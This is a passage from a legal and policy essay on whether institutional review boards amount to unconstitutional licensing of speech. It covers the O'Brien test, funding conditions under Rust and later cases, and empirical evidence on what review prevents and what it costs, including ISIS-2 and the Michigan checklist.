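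Some boards have eagerly judged research design. Katz repeats a story from Feeley's presidential address to the Law and Society Association, *Legality, Social Research, and the Challenge of Institutional Review Boards* (2007). The head of one university's board had told Feeley that if a project was badly designed, any risk was too great, even the harm of wasting a subject's time. This makes some sense for a drug trial, because a trial that cannot produce a useful answer exposes patients to danger for nothing. But applying the same rule to a ten-minute interview allows the board to reject any method it does not like.

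It is less clear whether boards also discriminate against opinions. Katz cites an experiment, published in 1985, in which Stephen Ceci and colleagues sent boards proposals that differed only in the political significance of what they set out to test. Katz counts the result as documented censorship. He also describes an anonymous questionnaire for gay Mormons about their attitudes to their church. Brigham Young University's board blocked it, while Idaho State University's board found no problem with the same design. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, it is hard to believe that Brigham Young's board was mainly worried about a leak. But the university belongs to the church and might well have stopped the study without any federal rule. The case shows that a board can be used to suppress a topic, but it is weaker evidence that the government suppressed this one.

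### Applying the *O'Brien* test

On another view, the government regulates only what happens to research subjects, and any effect on speech is incidental. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which advised the federal government on the rules, took roughly this view in 1978. It concluded that the government could regulate research methods to protect "interests in health, order and safety". If this view is right, the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the draft-card burning case, applies, and the government can defend the rules much more easily.

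The drug trial passes the test fairly easily. Congress has power over the sale of drugs, and keeping patients alive is an important interest unrelated to suppressing anyone's views. The last part of the test limits how far a rule may restrict speech, but courts do not require the mildest rule imaginable. Review before the trial seems reasonable when a patient may die, because a later lawsuit cannot undo the death.

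The sociologist's interviews are a harder case. Hamburger doubts that Congress has any general power over research. He also denies that the government's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, because he thinks regulating research as such suppresses it. This second argument is too quick, since the law in *O'Brien* also stopped a man from expressing himself, and the Court upheld it because the government wanted the draft cards for a reason unrelated to expression.

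If a thief steals the sociologist's notebook, the harm to the workers comes from a failure to lock a drawer. A rule that she must store names separately from answers protects them whatever she asked, so it looks like regulation of conduct. But if a question upsets a worker by making him think about his drinking, the harm comes from the meaning of her words, and a rule against it regulates content. Hamburger reports that in 2004 the National Science Foundation was telling boards that "moral harm", social stigma, upset and worry could all be reasons to refuse a study. OHRP's guidebook warned that people may feel stress from merely talking about their own selfishness. The government could not punish a newspaper for making its readers feel guilty, and *O'Brien* gives it little support for preventing the same feeling in an interview.

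The two kinds of reason are not always easy to tell apart. Katz describes a study by Ruth Malone and local residents, who wanted to find out how many shops in a poor neighbourhood illegally sold single cigarettes. Although prosecutors had promised in writing not to charge anyone, the board at the University of California, San Francisco, blocked the study, saying it would be unethical to give shop clerks an occasion to break the law. That reason concerns the people in the study, but Katz thinks the board was protecting the cigarette sellers as a business group, whose profits the study might have hurt. The *O'Brien* test depends on the government's interest, so a court would have to decide whether to believe the board's stated reason.

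The test also does not guarantee a win for the government. Michael Davidson, then a law student, applied it to research in 1977 and concluded that the rules of the time were unconstitutional. He proposed a standard that would vary with how much physical action a study involved, and he would have required the government to prove that regulation was needed.

There are other ways to protect people who answer questions. Feeley suggests a process that would start only when someone complained. Katz would rather review the ethics of fieldwork after it has happened, because a researcher who lives among her subjects cannot predict what will put them at risk. For example, a researcher who plans to interview suspected terrorists can promise anonymity on a form, but neither she nor her board knows who will be watching when she arrives. If Katz is right, advance approval protects these subjects rather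 badly, which makes it harder to claim that the restriction is essential.

### The review process and the safeguards for licences

*O'Brien* was a criminal prosecution, and a licensing procedure can pass its test and still be unlawful. Even a picnic permit must have clear standards and a way to seek review in court. The table compares the boards with the two schemes described earlier.

| | Film licence after *Freedman* | Chicago park permit in *Thomas* | Review board under the Common Rule |
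|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to make the case | The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film | The city must explain a refusal in writing | The researcher must satisfy the board, which must explain a refusal in writing |
| Time limit | A short period fixed in advance | 28 days at most | None |
| Access to a court | The censor must go to court himself, and the court must decide promptly | The applicant can appeal to the superintendent and then to a state court | The rule provides no appeal outside the board |
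| Standard | Whether the law protects the film | Thirteen listed grounds, none about the message | Among other things, whether the risks are "reasonable" given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge |

If the rule is content-based, as Hamburger thinks, the boards fail every part of *Freedman*. If it is content-neutral, they have to meet only the milder requirements of *Thomas*, but they still have problems. A professor at a state university might be able to sue under general constitutional law, but the rule itself doesn't provide for judicial review, let alone prompt review.

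The standard is also weak. A report on the website of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) points out that members must form their own view of the risks and of the importance of a colleague's results, and refuse permission if the two do not balance. OHRP's guidebook, as Hamburger quotes it, said the decision often depends on "prevailing community standards and subjective determinations of risk and benefit", and that different boards may therefore disagree about the same study.

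The Supreme Court has been strict about this kind of discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), it struck down a city ordinance that let the mayor decide who could put newspaper vending machines on the pavement. The Court held the ordinance unconstitutional because the mayor could abuse this power, even though he had not done so. A board that may weigh the importance of a sociologist's work has at least as much room to favour the views it likes as the mayor did.

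Feeley compares the boards with the local censors who judged obscenity by the standards of their own communities. He limits the comparison because the boards ban relatively few studies outright. He worries more about scholars who never propose a study because they expect trouble, as film studios cut their own scripts under the Hays Commission, Hollywood's self-censorship body. Stark responds to the complaint about arbitrary decisions by arguing that applying any rule takes interpretation. Judges also interpret rules, but they publish their reasons and a higher court can correct them.

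Chen (2015), in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws*, takes these defects as a reason to repair the system. He agrees with Hamburger that the Common Rule is a content-based prior restraint and gives boards too much discretion. He also criticises it for not guaranteeing researchers an effective remedy. But he thinks a rule that confined boards to protecting participants, without judging the content of research, would be constitutional, and that the government could then apply it to all research on people, whoever paid for it. Such a board could ask the sociologist how she will store her notes, but not decide whether drinking on night shifts is worth studying.

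Some laws already draw the boundary more narrowly than the Common Rule. Chen quotes a New York statute that covers research involving "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body of the subject". This definition plainly includes the drug trial but would be hard to stretch to a question about party preference. Taiwanese law requires review of research that uses people's specimens or medical information, but the health department has excluded social, behavioural and humanities research.

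None of this would satisfy Hamburger where the research consists of words, because he thinks better procedures cannot make a licence to speak acceptable. Readers who doubt his absolute rule will probably prefer Chen's position, which takes the constitutional objection seriously but still has someone check the doses given to research subjects.

### Interviews compared with drugs and surgery

Most of Hamburger's argument holds for interviews and surveys. The researcher needs permission, the permission covers an exchange of words, and the rule requires it because of what she hopes to learn. His claim that licensing speech is absolutely banned is doubtful, but a heavy presumption against licensing would support his argument nearly as well. The board's power to control the wording of questions and the choice of topic, and to judge the importance of the results, is very hard to defend. Requiring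 her to keep records in a locked drawer is much easier to justify, because a careless researcher can do harm that has nothing to do with her ideas.

Hamburger's argument is much weaker for drugs and surgery. Swallowing a pill is not speech, and he concedes that the government may license dangerous treatments. He dislikes the boards in medicine too, and Columbia Law School's *The Threat to Academic Freedom on Campus* reports his view that they stifle knowledge that would save lives. But that objection is about the boards' consequences, and it would apply equally to a slow drug regulator.

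Hamburger's remaining complaint is that the rule singles out researchers. A surgeon may try a new procedure on his own judgement, and Hamburger says surgeons tend to seek a board's approval only when they expect to publish. The patient undergoes the same operation either way. At first sight, this example supports him as strongly as the one about the three people with their question.

It is not quite as good, because the surgeon's purpose makes a difference to the patient. A surgeon who is treating someone outside a trial chooses what he thinks is best for that person. In a trial, the patient's treatment may depend on the study's plan, sometimes by lot, in order to learn something that will help other people. The patient therefore has a reason to want an independent check, even if nobody publishes the results. The hospital worker has no such reason to fear the sociologist more than the journalist,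 since both want his answer for their own purposes. The aim of producing general knowledge is therefore a fair sign of extra danger in surgery, but a poor one in an interview.

Many studies involve both treatment and questions. A physician testing a blood-pressure drug, for example, will also ask patients about their drinking. A court that followed this reasoning would let the board control the dose but would scrutinize any attempt to control the questions much more closely.

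### What the courts have left open

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Common Rule licenses speech or whether the First Amendment protects the gathering of scientific data as such. Its decisions in *Lovell*, *Freedman* and *Thomas* address licensing, but they concern pamphlets, films and the use of parks.

Researchers have given the courts few chances to rule on the constitutional question. Robertson wrote in 1982 that neither scientists nor their institutions had challenged Congress's power to attach these conditions to its funding, perhaps because they expected to lose. When historians tried to get out of board review in 2003, they argued that the rule did not cover oral history and made no constitutional argument. Feeley would like the boards to lose much of their power, but he doubts that an American court would rule against them under the doctrine of prior restraint.

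Much of the difficulty comes from funding. Chen, citing a 2007 article by the law professor James Weinstein, describes the Common Rule as a funding policy. A private university that breaks it may lose federal support but does not face a fine or prosecution under the rule. A court could therefore uphold the boards as a condition of a grant without deciding whether they license speech.

A few state laws would make it harder to avoid Hamburger's question of whether review boards license speech. Chen notes that Virginia makes it a misdemeanour to ignore its review requirement and that New York can impose a penalty of up to $2,000. Maryland's law applies to "all research using a human subject", whether or not it is federally funded. If Maryland tried to stop a sociologist from asking forty people whether they had ever been drunk at work, she could ask a judge to decide the question without any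 argument about grants.

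## Whether government may require review as a condition of funding

Most researchers who object to review have to address grants, because few states have a law like Maryland's. A political scientist's university requires her to show her questions to a board, largely because it wants federal research money, but no federal statute requires her to do so. Defenders of the boards say that a university free to refuse the money cannot complain about the terms. Hamburger replies that the government has used the money to get something it could not lawfully command.

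### How a grant binds people who never applied for one

A university that wants federal money for research on people must first give the government an assurance, which an official signs on the university's behalf. The university then adopts a policy requiring professors and students to get a board's approval, and enforces it with its ordinary powers as an employer and a school. Hamburger quotes a 2004 email from Columbia University's provost to the main campus, warning that conducting such research without the right training and review "could have serious consequences".

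The university has good reason to be strict, because one careless researcher can put everyone else's funding at risk. OHRP can suspend the whole assurance over a single study. Its predecessor briefly shut down research at about half a dozen institutions in the late 1990s, and Greg Koski, a former head of OHRP, wrote that the suspensions had created "a climate of fear".

The university agrees to the condition and receives the money, but the condition restricts individual researchers, some of whom work in fields that attract few federal grants. A student who pays for her own survey may still need the board's approval, even though she has accepted nothing from the government.

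### How review spread to research without federal money

In 1979 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed to require board review of research on people at the institutions it supported, even when it did not fund the study. Pool attacked this proposal as a prior restraint. After the protests, the department retreated to an option on the assurance form that let an institution apply the federal rules to all its research on people, whoever paid for it. An institution that chose this option also let federal officials enforce the rules against its research without federal funding.

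For a while this option was mostly nominal. In the 1990s just under five hundred institutions held the standard assurance for places with many researchers, and according to Hamburger only about half a dozen had declined to extend it. The government's sample text did not provide a way to decline. A former head of a university board told Hamburger that when an institution declined, officials strongly urged it to reconsider.

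After 2000, OHRP accepted refusals more readily. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they announced that they would remove the option from the form. They also dropped a requirement that every assurance include a statement of ethical principles governing all of the institution's research on people, funded or not. The government therefore has much less formal control over unfunded research than it had when Hamburger wrote.

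A university can still review all its research if the option is removed. By 2004 the University of Chicago had declined to extend its assurance, but it still told its researchers that all research on people under its auspices needed approval. Declining freed the university from reporting to OHRP about the unfunded research.

Fear of lawsuits helps to explain why universities also review research that the government does not fund. Suppose a participant in an unfunded study is hurt and sues the university for negligence. Her lawyer will point out that the university reviews its federally funded studies but did not review this one. If a board had approved the study, the university could offer the approval as evidence that it took care. The AAUP set out both arguments in a 2001 report and predicted that any university's lawyers would advise it to review everything. The National Commission, a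 federal advisory body, had anticipated this in 1978, when it wrote that widespread use of the boards "may create a standard of care for the conduct of all research".

In *"Ingenious Arguments" or a Serious Constitutional Problem?*, a reply to the law professor Richard Epstein, Hamburger (2007) called negligence law the most far-reaching constraint. He accepted that the government no longer openly pressed universities to review unfunded work, but argued that it no longer needed to, because its earlier conditions had already made board review the standard by which a court would judge whether a university had been negligent.

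### Why defenders think the condition takes nothing away

The AAUP exists to defend academic freedom, so the support in its 2001 report was useful to the boards. The report said that critics of prior review wrongly assumed researchers had a right to federal money without promising to protect the people they study. Agencies already judge whether a proposal is good science before they pay for it, and nobody calls that censorship. By the same reasoning, they may ask whether the risks are reasonable. A researcher who dislikes the terms can turn down the grant and be no worse off than if the agency had never offered it. The government relies on the same power when it refuses to pay for certain experiments on dangerous pathogens.

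The argument works well for a study that the grant pays for, but it doesn't justify requiring permission from a professor who has no grant. For that case, the AAUP argued that every researcher has a professional duty not to harm people, whoever pays for the research, so a university does not violate academic freedom by enforcing that duty. Hamburger objects that surgeons, reporters and bus drivers also have duties not to harm people, and that these duties do not settle whether the government may make any of them ask permission before speaking.

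The AAUP's position changed considerably over the next twelve years. In 2006 it recommended that surveys, interviews and observation in public places be exempt from review when the subjects are competent adults, and that researchers not need a board to confirm the exemption. In 2013 it went further, proposing to exempt any study of competent adults that either carried no more than minimal risk or consisted entirely of speech or writing freely exchanged with the researcher. Under either proposal, the political scientist could start her two hundred interviews without consulting a board. Both proposals concerned what the rule should say, so a person could accept them and still believe that the government was entitled to make the old terms a condition of funding.

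### Buying research and regulating it

An unconstitutional condition requires the recipient of a government benefit to give up a constitutional right. The doctrine is notoriously messy, and Hamburger tries to simplify it by asking whether the government is buying something or regulating somebody. The government may pay an employee to keep quiet about what he learns at work, since that defines the job, but not to keep quiet about everything. Nor may it use a payment as a substitute for a law that the First Amendment would forbid.

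Hamburger adds that the university's consent does not matter much, because the First Amendment limits what Congress may do and a university cannot enlarge the powers of Congress by consenting. This argument proves less than it seems to. Hamburger allows people to waive particular uses of their rights in return for money, so somebody still has to decide whether a given condition is a waiver or a law.

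His evidence that the Common Rule is really a law rather than a condition of funding is uneven. He argues that a government that only wanted to avoid paying for dangerous research would have left out surveys and historical work. But an agency that pays for a survey can insist on precautions that most people would think excessive. He is much more persuasive about how far the condition reached. The 1979 proposal, the assurances of the 1990s and the statement of principles for all research on people are hard to explain as terms for research the government was buying. Even the statute behind the rules requires a board to review research "conducted at or supported by" the institution, whether or not the grant pays for it.

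### Where the courts have drawn the line

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court upheld a rule that clinics could not use federal family-planning money to counsel patients about abortion. Although the rule restricted what doctors said to patients, the Court allowed it because it applied only to the funded project, not the organisation running the project. The organisation could still provide and promote abortion through a separate programme with other money.

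The justices added that because a university is a traditional place for free expression, the First Amendment's limits on vague and overbroad rules restrict what the government can control there through its grants. The remark decided nothing in *Rust*, which did not involve universities, but Hamburger gives it considerable weight. Unlike a doctor in a clinic, who delivers the service the clinic has agreed to provide, a professor is supposed to choose her own questions, so a government that works through her university is using one party to control another.

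Four months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied *Rust* to research in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991). The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, had planned a five-year study of an artificial heart device at two universities, each receiving about $1.5 million. According to the court's opinion, the contract could include a clause requiring researchers to get government approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results. Stanford objected to the clause and sued. Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford because the clause was broader than the restriction in *Rust*, according to the Stanford University News Service. He warned that a ruling the other way would be "an invitation to censorship wherever government funds flow".

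*Stanford* shows that a court may strike down a condition even when it concerns only the research the government is funding. It is still an awkward precedent for challenging the Common Rule. The heart researchers needed approval to share their findings from the same agency whose project might look bad, whereas a review board usually doesn't restrict publication. The decision also came from a single trial judge, so other courts need not follow it.

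In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that the government may specify what a programme pays for but may not use the money to control speech outside the programme. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes, who were among the people they most needed to reach. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two, because a group that had pledged its opposition to prostitution could hardly take a neutral position when spending its own money.

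Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that the line is not always clear, because the government can describe almost any condition as part of the programme. For instance, it could say that it is buying research from institutions that protect everybody they study. The old requirement that institutions adopt ethical principles for all their research rather resembled that example. It also somewhat resembled the prostitution pledge, since the institution had to commit itself to a moral position that also applied to work the government did not fund. In 1979 Robertson thought a court was unlikely to object if the government required review of unfunded research as a condition of a grant. After the 2013 ruling on the pledge, that prediction looks doubtful for research that consists of speech.

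In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a funding condition is not unconstitutional if Congress could have imposed the same requirement directly. The government can therefore more easily justify requiring review of the physician's drug trial, where no speech is at stake. For the interviews, applying the rule depends on whether requiring approval amounts to licensing speech.

### The grant terminations of 2025

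More recent litigation concerns the many university grants that federal agencies ended in 2025 under President Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Six University of California researchers sued. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that, according to their lawyers, agencies searched proposals for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered three agencies to restore grants while the case continued.

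On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld part of the lower court's order in *Thakur v. Trump* and reversed the rest. The judges accepted that the government may choose which programmes to fund, but thought it had probably violated the First Amendment by ending individual grants within existing programmes because of the views it saw in them. Researchers who complained only of receiving an unexplained form letter lost the order's protection, because such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over government contracts. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and no justice noted a dissent. The refusal leaves the upheld part of the order in force but does not endorse the Ninth Circuit's reasoning or bind courts elsewhere.

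Other appeals courts may well disagree. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that the Fourth Circuit threw out an injunction against the same two presidential orders earlier in the year. On 5 October, the First Circuit heard the government's appeal against a trial judge's order to restore more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard. It had not ruled by 20 November. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the judges "there's no First Amendment right to money". Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* adds that he mostly argued that Harvard was in the wrong court, so the judges could decide the appeal without saying much about free speech.

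His remark resembles what Robertson and the AAUP had said about review boards, and the *Thakur* judges did not think it settled the question. But they were dealing with officials who punished particular views, which the Common Rule does not tell boards to do. *Thakur* would help the political scientist if a board refused her study because it disliked the conclusion she might reach, but it would give her little help if she objected to review itself.

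### Two sets of interviews

Suppose the political scientist carries out her two hundred interviews twice, in different towns. A National Science Foundation grant pays for the first set, and she pays for the second herself. Her university requires the board's approval for both.

The government has the better case on the first set. The condition covers the project the government is paying for, and the agency has already judged whether the topic is important, so she can hardly object when a board considers the same question. She can keep and publish her findings. Her best argument rests on the caution in *Rust*, because a standard as loose as "reasonable" gives the board room to strike out questions it finds distasteful. A judge might limit the board's power over her questions but still require review.

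The Court in *Rust* also assumed that the clinics could speak elsewhere with other money. If the university requires approval for all research, the political scientist has no such alternative while she works there. The condition on her first study is therefore easier to defend if her second is actually free of it.

On the second set, Hamburger would have had a very good case in the 1990s, when the government was using its funding of some research to control other research. The Supreme Court later condemned that practice in the prostitution case. Today Hamburger would find it harder to show that the government is responsible. A private university may make its own rules, and the First Amendment does not stop it from being overcautious. The Amendment applies directly to a state university, though courts also let public employers control much of what their staff do at work.

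Hamburger is right that a state acts when its courts award damages for negligence, but the award follows an injury and does not require anyone to ask permission. The university chooses licensing to avoid the award. It could instead train researchers, set rules for storing names and punish people who break them. Hamburger answers that the government spent decades making every other method look careless. That history is plausible, but it identifies little that a judge could strike down.

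The risk of a lawsuit over interviews may also be smaller than universities think. A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove an injury that the law recognises, and a voter who felt briefly uncomfortable will struggle to do so. A leaked list of names could be more serious.

### Carpenter's proposal

The law professor Dale Carpenter offered a remedy in 2007 that does not depend on winning the constitutional argument. Under his proposal, civil courts would not admit a university's failure to apply the Common Rule to research without federal funding as evidence against it. An injured participant could still sue, but she would have to show what the university did wrong without relying on the missing approval. Carpenter also proposed changes that would apply regardless of who funded the research, including an exemption for oral history and other research based on interviews. For social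 science generally, he wanted boards to review studies only after an ethical breach had caused harm.

The evidence rule is a modest change that targets the right incentive. It would let a university tell the political scientist to go ahead with her second set of interviews without giving a future plaintiff an easy argument. But it deals with only half of what the AAUP described in 2001. Unless the rule also excluded evidence of a board's approval, a cautious university would still want that approval on file to defend itself.

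## What review of human research prevents and what it costs

The funding cases depend on who pays for a study and how far the conditions reach, so a judge could decide them without knowing whether review boards protect anybody. The rest of the dispute depends heavily on whether they do. A serious danger may override even a strong presumption against licensing, and a restriction that prevents nothing is hard to justify under any test. The review system has run for half a century, yet there is surprisingly little evidence on whether it protects people.

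### What would have to be measured

A fair assessment would count the people boards save from harm, the studies they delay, the studies they change, and the studies researchers never propose because they expect trouble. Delay is the easiest to measure, since boards record when an application arrives and when they approve it. Anyone with access to the files can also compare a plan before and after review, though deciding whether a change improved the plan takes judgement.

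The harms that review prevents leave almost no trace. If a board makes a physician lower the dose in a blood-pressure trial and every patient survives, nobody learns what the higher dose would have done. Abandoned research ideas are just as hard to find, because nobody files an application for them.

It is hard to measure what review prevents by comparing reviewed studies with similar unreviewed ones, because the rules leave few unreviewed studies where the risks are serious. Deaths are also too rare for an easy comparison. Suppose that research would kill 2 in every 10,000 volunteers without review, and that review halves the number. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need well over 200,000 volunteers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Institutional Review Boards*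 (2023) that the trials behind the 50 new therapies the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2021 had about 38,000 participants altogether.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, mentions an international study whose researchers complained that a New Zealand ethics committee was overzealous. He points out that the committee may instead have been the only one to notice a real risk. Knowing what each committee asked for would not settle which was right.

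### What researchers and auditors have found

Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched the English-language literature up to March 2014 and found 198 empirical studies of ethics review. None was a controlled trial of review or its procedures. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants, whom review exists to protect. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, had earlier reviewed research on American boards and concluded that data on the risks participants actually experience would help.

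There is more evidence about the burdens of review, but it is also limited. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, gathered 52 studies and counted a burden only if it did nothing to protect participants. They found enough evidence to conclude that boards impose such burdens, but not enough to estimate their size or to base reforms on. The one exception was multi-site studies, where they thought separate reviews by several local boards were probably burdensome.

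GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending since 1998 that they find a way to do so. The agencies had no validated measure, and they could not easily separate a board's contribution from that of the researcher, the sponsor or the hospital. While revising the Common Rule, they considered a central database of injuries and other bad outcomes in research, but dropped it after many commenters doubted that such varied data would support general conclusions. HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to look for better measures.

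Federal inspectors visit boards to check whether they follow the regulations. Between 2010 and 2021, the most common faults cited in the FDA's letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures. *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (Coleman and Bouësseau, 2008) likewise criticizes audits and accreditation for examining mostly structure and process. A board could pass every inspection and still approve a dangerous trial, or keep sloppy minutes and be very good at spotting an unsafe dose.

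### One study at forty-three clinics

The best evidence of waste comes from researchers who sent the same study to many boards. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes an observational study that needed approval at 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, thirty-one sent it to the full board, one declared it exempt, and one refused it as too risky.

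Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the applications over nineteen months, more than a hundred hours per clinic. Roughly three-quarters of the sites sent the paperwork back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form, but only about one in eight asked for a substantive change. Two insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

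Those forty-three decisions cannot all have been correct. It is hard to think of a danger that would justify both an exemption and a refusal, though the variation does not show which boards were wrong. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* reports a similar spread in a smaller study. Researchers who wanted to observe heart surgery at five hospitals encountered everything from an exemption to full review, and waited between six weeks and six months.

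Both examples involve separate local reviews, which the single-board rule of 2020 was meant to reduce for federally supported research. They are less informative about a study at one university. Hunter cites figures from New South Wales that give a rough idea of an ordinary wait. Applications there spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committees and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making changes.

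### The Michigan checklist

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University worked with 67 Michigan hospitals on a short checklist of precautions, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Goeschel's *Improving ICU care* reports results from 103 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. After sixteen to eighteen months, the overall rate was about a third of its starting level. Goeschel was the project's principal investigator in Michigan. The project had no comparison group of hospitals, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

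The project's published success led to a federal investigation, which *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008) traces to a single complaint. In November 2007 OHRP found that the project had broken the rules, because its organisers had treated it as an effort to improve care when it was also research on people. The surgeon Atul Gawande protested in the *New York Times* that Johns Hopkins had been forced to halt the programme in Michigan and its plans for New Jersey and Rhode Island (quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*).

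Gawande's account made the damage in Michigan sound worse than it was. The hospitals temporarily stopped some data collection and reporting, but the ruling did not affect their safety practices, according to ECRI's *Michigan’s Focus on ICU Patient Safety Achieves Success* (2008). Doctors could still wash their hands and use the checklist. Nobody seems to have counted how many infections, if any, resulted from the interruption or from delays in other states.

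The episode still looks bad for the regulators. When OHRP (2008) closed the case that February, it said that the original project would probably have qualified for expedited review, in which one experienced board member can approve a project, and for a waiver of patients' consent. OHRP also agreed that the hospitals no longer needed approval, because they were now using the checklist only to treat patients. The case is a strong example of Hamburger's complaint that the rule depends on what people hope to learn.

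### Counting the lives lost to delay

In 2011, the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider tried to quantify the harm caused by delay. They used ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks that recruited about 17,200 patients in sixteen countries between 1985 and 1987. British doctors could obtain consent by mentioning that the patient would be in a study, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain supplied 6,000 patients, and the much larger United States supplied only 400. Whitney and Schneider calculated that the trial would have finished eight months earlier if American hospitals had recruited as fast as British ones.

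They then multiplied four numbers:

- About 19,633 American heart attack patients a month were suitable for the treatment.
- The treatment lowered their death rate by 5.6 percentage points.
- The results came eight months late.
- Use of the treatment eventually rose by 75 percentage points.

The product is about 6,600 deaths. (The published figure is 6,538, and the small difference probably comes from rounding the death rate.) The estimate covers only the United States, although the late results also affected patients elsewhere.

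The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts from Whitney and Schneider's figures and then varies them. The last three rows are illustrations that do not come from their work.

| Assumption | Fall in death rate | Months of delay | Rise in use | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their main figures | 5.6 points | 8 | 75 points | 6,600 |
| The lowest figures they discuss | 4.5 points | 6 | 68 points | 3,600 |
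| The highest figures they discuss | 6.6 points | 20 | 79 points | 20,500 |
| Six of the eight months were the price of proper consent | 5.6 points | 2 | 75 points | 1,650 |
| The treatment does not work | 0 | 8 | 75 points | 0 |
| A modest treatment for 10,000 patients a year | 1 point | 2 | 50 points | 8 |

Hunter objects that slow recruitment in ISIS-2 came from asking for consent, which researchers ought to do whether or not a board makes them. He is right that the delay did not come from reviewing paperwork. But one can agree that patients should consent and still object to giving someone a 1,750-word form in the middle of a heart attack. Some of the eight months may have been justified by the need for consent and some may have resulted from bad rules, but the trial does not show how much of each. American cardiologists may also have had other reasons for recruiting slowly.

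Basing the estimate on a famous success also inflates it. Many trials find no benefit, and delaying those causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider admitted that ISIS-2 was unusual, but some later critics have used their number less carefully. A complete estimate would also average in trials that failed or found modest benefits, then subtract any lives that review saved.

Hunter adds that researchers do other useful work while they wait, so delaying one project need not reduce the total amount of research. This is a good reply when a researcher has other equally valuable projects to work on. It is much weaker in an epidemic, when other projects are no substitute for the urgent one. It also doesn't help when the rules slow recruitment after a trial has begun, as supposedly happened in ISIS-2.

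The calculation shows that a short delay to an important trial can cause more deaths than most research scandals, but it doesn't establish that review boards cause thousands of deaths a year.

### What happened without review, and what boards change

The case for review starts with what doctors did when they could decide for themselves. Henry Beecher's 1966 article described twenty-two examples. In one, researchers withheld an effective drug from some charity patients with typhoid, and Beecher reported that 23 people died who would have been expected to live if they had received it. In another, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients after telling them only that they would receive "some cells".

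These doctors worked openly, and several published their results in good journals, as did the Tuskegee researchers. In 1969 a government panel of medical experts considered ending the Tuskegee study but let it continue. Neither professional conscience nor review by a committee protected the men in Macon County.

Scandals on this scale have become rarer in the United States since review began. Prior review probably deserves some of the credit, since a researcher would now have to describe the typhoid study to a board that includes someone from outside the hospital. But lawsuits, newspapers, medical journals and attitudes to consent also changed over those years, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline is due to review.

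Boards also change many of the plans they review. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21 percent did not address ways to reduce it. These figures do not prove neglect, since a panel may accept a safe plan without comment, but weighing risks against benefits is one of a board's main tasks.

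Hunter finds some indirect evidence of benefit in a study of ethics committees' decision letters. One can infer the harms that the committees prevented from the problems they raised, and most of these harms were fairly minor. The quality of scientific scrutiny also seems uneven. *Flying Blind* reports that in interviews, board members consistently said they did not evaluate scientific merit systematically, and some felt unqualified to do so. Some critics complain that boards meddle in research design and others that boards ignore it, and both may be right about different boards.

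### Deaths and failures under review

Jesse Gelsinger was eighteen and had a liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. In September 1999 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed, and he died four days later. The university's board, a federal advisory committee and the FDA had all reviewed the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment.

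In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins, volunteered for a study of how the airways stay open. She inhaled a chemical called hexamethonium, her lungs failed, and she died about a month later. The researchers had missed articles from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage, and the review board approved the study without demanding better evidence of safety. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) then suspended nearly all federally supported research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days.

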